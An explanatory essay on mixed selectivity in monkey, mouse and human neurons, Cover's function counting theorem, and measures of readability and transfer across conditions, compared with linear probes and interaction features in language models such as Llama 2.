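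### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists call a neuron selective for a variable if its average firing rate changes with that variable. A neuron has mixed selectivity if its rate depends on more than one variable. Suppose a neuron fires 10 + 3a + 2b times per second. It has linear mixed selectivity, because switching a from -1 to +1 adds 6 spikes per second whatever b is. If the rate is 10 + 3a + 2b + 2ab, the same switch adds 10 spikes per second when b is +1 and 2 when b is -1. The neuron then has non-linear mixed selectivity, and the coefficient of ab is its coordinate in the interaction vector γ.

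Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw two different objects one after the other and had to remember both, in order. After a delay, it either judged whether a second sequence matched the first (recognition) or, when shown three objects, looked at the original two in the right order (recall). The four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two kinds of test gave 24 conditions.

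Many neurons had non-linear mixed selectivity. One responded to a certain object in first position, but more strongly in recognition trials than in recall trials. Another responded mainly to two of the objects in second position, but only in recall trials and only after a particular first object.

Rigotti and colleagues also added noise to each neuron's responses so that its average firing rate was the same for both kinds of test. They could still decode the kind of test from the whole population, and accuracy rose during the trial as the monkeys had more objects to remember. If the averages match exactly, a single linear readout trained with a standard loss can do no better than a constant guess, as with linear erasure. But a decoder can succeed by first identifying the condition and then looking up its kind of test, if the interactions keep the conditions distinguishable.

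### Counting what a linear readout can do

To measure how many combinations the neurons encoded, Rigotti and colleagues counted the yes/no classifications of the 24 conditions that a linear readout could perform. The link between this count and the number of dimensions comes from a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. If P points are in general position in d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide them into "yes" and "no" in

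C(P, d) = 2 · [(P-1 choose 0) + (P-1 choose 1) + … + (P-1 choose d)]

ways. In a plane, general position means that no three points lie on a line, and in three dimensions, that no four lie on a plane.

For the four combinations of two features, the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 functions that a linear probe can read if the combinations form a parallelogram, and 2(1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16 if they form a tetrahedron. Both match the earlier counts.

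Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Every division of the old points remains possible, with the new point on one side or the other. If the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a slight shift puts that point on either side, so this division counts twice. There are C(P, d-1) such divisions, and therefore

C(P+1, d) = C(P, d) + C(P, d-1)

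For example, a line can divide three corners of a parallelogram in all 8 ways. In 6 of these cases, the line can also pass through the fourth corner, so a line can divide all four corners in 8 + 6 = 14 ways.

Purely additive codes of three or more features are not in general position. The eight combinations of three features form a box, and each face contains four of them. Only 104 of the 256 functions are readable, fewer than the 128 that Cover's formula would give.

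The 24 conditions in the memory task allow 2²⁴, or about 17 million, binary classifications. Rigotti and colleagues used cross-validation to estimate how many of these a linear readout could perform, and defined the dimensionality as the base-2 logarithm of that number. As they added neurons to the readout, the dimensionality approached its maximum of 24. It stayed below 8 for simulated neurons that had the same amount of noise but each encoded a single variable. An additive code has at most seven directions in this task, three for each object and one for the kind of test.

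Rigotti and colleagues combined neurons recorded at different times, and in the larger populations they included artificial neurons, made by exchanging the object labels in recorded responses. The logarithm differs from the number of dimensions. It is 3.8 for a parallelogram, which has two dimensions, and 4 for a tetrahedron, which has three.

### What changed when monkeys made mistakes

Rigotti and colleagues compared correct and incorrect recall trials to see whether the combinations mattered for behaviour, using 121 neurons recorded during enough error trials. Recall has 12 conditions, so the maximum dimensionality is 12. The measured dimensionality was close to 12 in correct trials and significantly lower before errors, but the identities of both objects were equally easy to decode in correct and incorrect trials.

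The drop in dimensionality came from the interactions. After the researchers subtracted the additive part of each neuron's response, dimensionality was still lower in error trials. After they subtracted the non-additive part instead, correct and error trials no longer differed significantly. The monkeys seem to have remembered the objects but failed to combine them consistently with the task. This is a correlation, however, and lapses of attention, for example, could weaken the interactions and separately cause the errors.

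*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice that had to combine two cues to decide which way to turn. The rewarded direction was the XOR of the cues, so this XOR was plainly useful to the mice, unlike "Alice XOR not" in Llama 2. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the XOR on error trials than on correct ones.

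Random connections could produce such interactions without any learning. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the 1,000 neurons in a simulated random network showed an interaction between two task variables. But Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* that simple models with fixed random connections only partly explain the mixed selectivity in prefrontal recordings.

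### Eight conditions and 35 ways to split them

A code that keeps all conditions equally distinct makes every combination readable but gives no basis for transfer. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, therefore measured both readability and transfer in the same neurons. They used two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. There were two sets of rules, called contexts, so the four images gave eight conditions.

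Changing the context reversed the correct action for every image. The correct action was therefore the XOR of the context and the action the image required in the first context. After seeing one image under the new rules, the monkeys performed above chance on images they had not yet seen since the change, so they must have inferred that the other rules had changed too.

Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to context, value (reward or no reward) and correct action, and most of the others have no obvious meaning. For the 35 splits, Bernardi and colleagues calculated three measures:

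- Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of a linear probe over all 35 splits, when the probe sees every condition in training.
- Cross-condition generalisation performance is a form of transfer across conditions. A probe trains on three conditions from each side of a split and classifies the remaining two. The result is an average over all choices of training conditions.
- The parallelism score pairs each condition on one side with one on the other and draws a vector between the members of each pair. It is the average cosine of the angles between these four vectors, for whichever of the 24 possible pairings gives the highest value.

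With only two features, one pairing for feature a gives vectors along α + γ and α - γ, and the other gives vectors along α + β and α - β. If α, β and γ are perpendicular, the score is high whenever either β or γ is short compared with α. The score therefore doesn't depend on which second feature the researcher names. In Othello-GPT, that choice determined whether there was an interaction.

The recordings came from the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Bernardi and colleagues analysed one period just before the brain responded to an image and another just after. In the earlier period, the neurons carried information about the previous trial. The table lists which of the three named variables transferred across conditions better than chance.

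| | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal | Anterior cingulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 629 | 414 | 335 |
| Average accuracy over 35 splits, before | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Variables that transferred, before | context, value | context, value, action | context, value, action |
| Average accuracy over 35 splits, after | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Variables that transferred, after | context, value, action | value, action | value, action, context weakly |

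Ordinary accuracy predicted transfer poorly. A probe for context was about 90% accurate in the anterior cingulate before the image appeared and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex afterward. Transfer accuracy was about 80% in the anterior cingulate but at chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

The interaction of context and image that determines the correct action transferred well in all three areas after the image appeared. This fits Shah's argument that useful XORs can be as salient as single features.

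Main effects of context, value and action could not account for all the readable splits. Without interactions, the eight averages would be the corners of a box, and a linear probe could perfectly make only 7 of the 35 splits. These are the three features themselves and four majority splits, such as whether at least two of the three features are +1. Bernardi and colleagues simulated such boxes, with equal and uncorrelated noise in every neuron, and adjusted the side lengths to match the measured transfer. In every area, average accuracy over the 35 splits was higher in the recordings than in any of 100 simulations.

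Transfer for context was also lower before errors, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate. Ordinary accuracy for context fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas, so the drops in the two prefrontal areas were nearly as large as those in transfer. The drops in ordinary accuracy were not significant, but their estimates were far more uncertain. The data therefore don't establish that transfer falls more than ordinary accuracy before errors.

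### How both measures can be high

Adding interactions makes more splits readable and reduces transfer, but not at the same rate. Suppose α and β each have length 1, γ is perpendicular to both, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1/4 in every direction. Four conditions have three balanced splits, a, b and their XOR. For probes that use the difference between the means, the results are:

| Length of γ | Accuracy on XOR | Average over three splits | Transfer of a across b | Cosine between α + γ and α - γ |
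|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100.0% | 1 |
| 1/4 | 84.1% | 94.7% | 100.0% | 0.88 |
| 1/2 | 97.7% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

When γ is half as long as α, the probe decodes XOR almost perfectly and transfer is only slightly worse. XOR decoding depends on the length of γ relative to the noise, while transfer depends mainly on the length of γ relative to α, as in the truth probes. If the noise is small, a wide range of lengths allows both accurate XOR decoding and good transfer. Bernardi and colleagues reached the same conclusion from simulations in which they distorted a square.

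Their recordings fit this description, particularly before the image appeared. At that point, a few principal components contained most of the variation, but a linear probe could still read most of the 35 splits. Marks similarly found "Alice XOR not" in Llama 2 only from the sixth principal component onwards.

### Artificial networks trained on similar tasks

Bernardi and colleagues also trained a network with two hidden layers to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as small or large. In the last hidden layer, only these two splits transferred significantly better than chance, but the average decoding accuracy over all 35 equal splits of the eight digits was 0.96. The XOR of "odd" and "large" could also be decoded, although the network never had to output it. A second network learned a version of the monkeys' task by trial and error. In many of the training runs, context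 transferred across conditions in its last layer, although neither the inputs nor the outputs explicitly included context.

In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) asked why some networks keep such extra combinations and others discard them. They trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of random inputs into two classes. Randomly placed clusters form a tetrahedron, so a linear probe could already read every split of the clusters from the inputs.

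The result depended on the neurons' activation function. Networks with tanh neurons, whose output levels off at -1 and +1, increasingly encoded only the class, which improved transfer but made the splits they had not learned harder to read. ReLU networks kept more of the inputs' structure, and the unlearned splits became easier to read during training.

This happens because, for each input, training changes a neuron's weights in proportion to the slope of its activation function at that input. A ReLU neuron has a slope of 0 when off and 1 when on, so it learns only from clusters that already activate it, and small initial preferences grow. A tanh neuron has a slope close to 0 for clusters it already responds to strongly, so it learns more from the other clusters in the same class, which evens out its responses.

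Alleman and colleagues tested this explanation by capping the ReLU function at 1, so that it levels off on both sides. The networks then behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting the ReLU to make it linear around zero had only a modest effect.

In another experiment, the network had to output two features of the four clusters, and XOR was the only balanced split it did not learn. In the ReLU version, about half the neurons came to respond mainly to one of the four clusters. These neurons are AND detectors, which create an interaction as a by-product. Tanh neurons did not specialise this way.

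Transfer also depended on the task. It was poor with either activation function when the four clusters formed a square and the classes were its diagonals, which required the network to compute XOR. Strong noise during training made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks. The difference between the two functions persisted in networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers and in image classifiers, though its size varied. Llama 2's neurons resemble ReLU neurons in having no upper limit on their output, but Alleman and colleagues did not test language models.

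### Evidence from people and from learning

Courellis and colleagues extended this approach to human neurons in 2024. In *The shape of our thoughts*, a post about the study, they conclude that the hippocampus is important for quickly acquiring and using abstract knowledge.

Other human recordings suggest that interactions may be less common in the hippocampus and nearby areas than in monkeys' prefrontal cortex. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* reports that only 50 of the neurons that responded to both the picture and the question encoded specific combinations of the two. Otherwise, the recorded neurons encoded picture and question largely separately. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* describes recordings from 737 single neurons and small groups of neurons in nine epilepsy patients who learned stories about familiar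 people. Responses to a person did not depend on the story. These tasks were much simpler than the monkeys', which may explain some of the difference.

Transfer can also fall below chance in the brain. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* studied people playing a prey-chasing game. A probe trained on whether the player was on the left or right of the screen scored 0.73 on the position of the prey being chased, but 0.32 on the other prey's. The probe's direction was partly reversed for the second prey, as truth probes' directions were for statements containing "not" in early layers of Llama. The paper counts this as a form of generalisation because a reversed code still carries the information, but a fixed readout would give the wrong answer.

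The geometry can change as an animal learns. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed monkeys that learned to use colour as a context, first with one pair of colours and then with a second pair as well. Early on, a neuron's preference for one context with the first pair was not significantly correlated with its preference with the second (-0.15). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a probe for context trained on one pair also worked on the other.

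*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* used high-frequency stimulation to interfere with signals from the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The dimensionality of cortical activity rose and transfer across conditions fell. Stronger interactions relative to main effects would explain both changes, but so could more variable activity.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

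The monkey experiments support the claims that weak interactions in language models can be readable without ruining transfer, and that useful interactions can become as prominent as single features. The experiments are weaker evidence that a network encodes useless combinations. Most of the 35 splits were meaningless, but the monkeys had a reason to distinguish all eight conditions, and a code that distinguishes them all can make even meaningless splits readable. There was no comparable reason for Llama 2 to distinguish the four combinations of "Alice" or "Bob" with or without "not".

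The scatter around each average also has a different source in neurons than in language models. A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same image, whereas a language model produces essentially the same activation each time it processes the same text. In Marks's data, the scatter came from variation in the cities and countries in the statements. How readable an interaction appears in a language model therefore depends partly on what else the researcher varied. The same problem affects the vision tests by Kutluozen and colleagues, which use transfer between drawing styles.

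Testing every split is practical only for very small sets of features. Three two-valued features give eight conditions and 35 balanced splits, while five give 32 conditions and about 300 million balanced splits. For a language model, researchers must choose which combinations to test, and their choice can favour either meaningful combinations or arbitrary ones.
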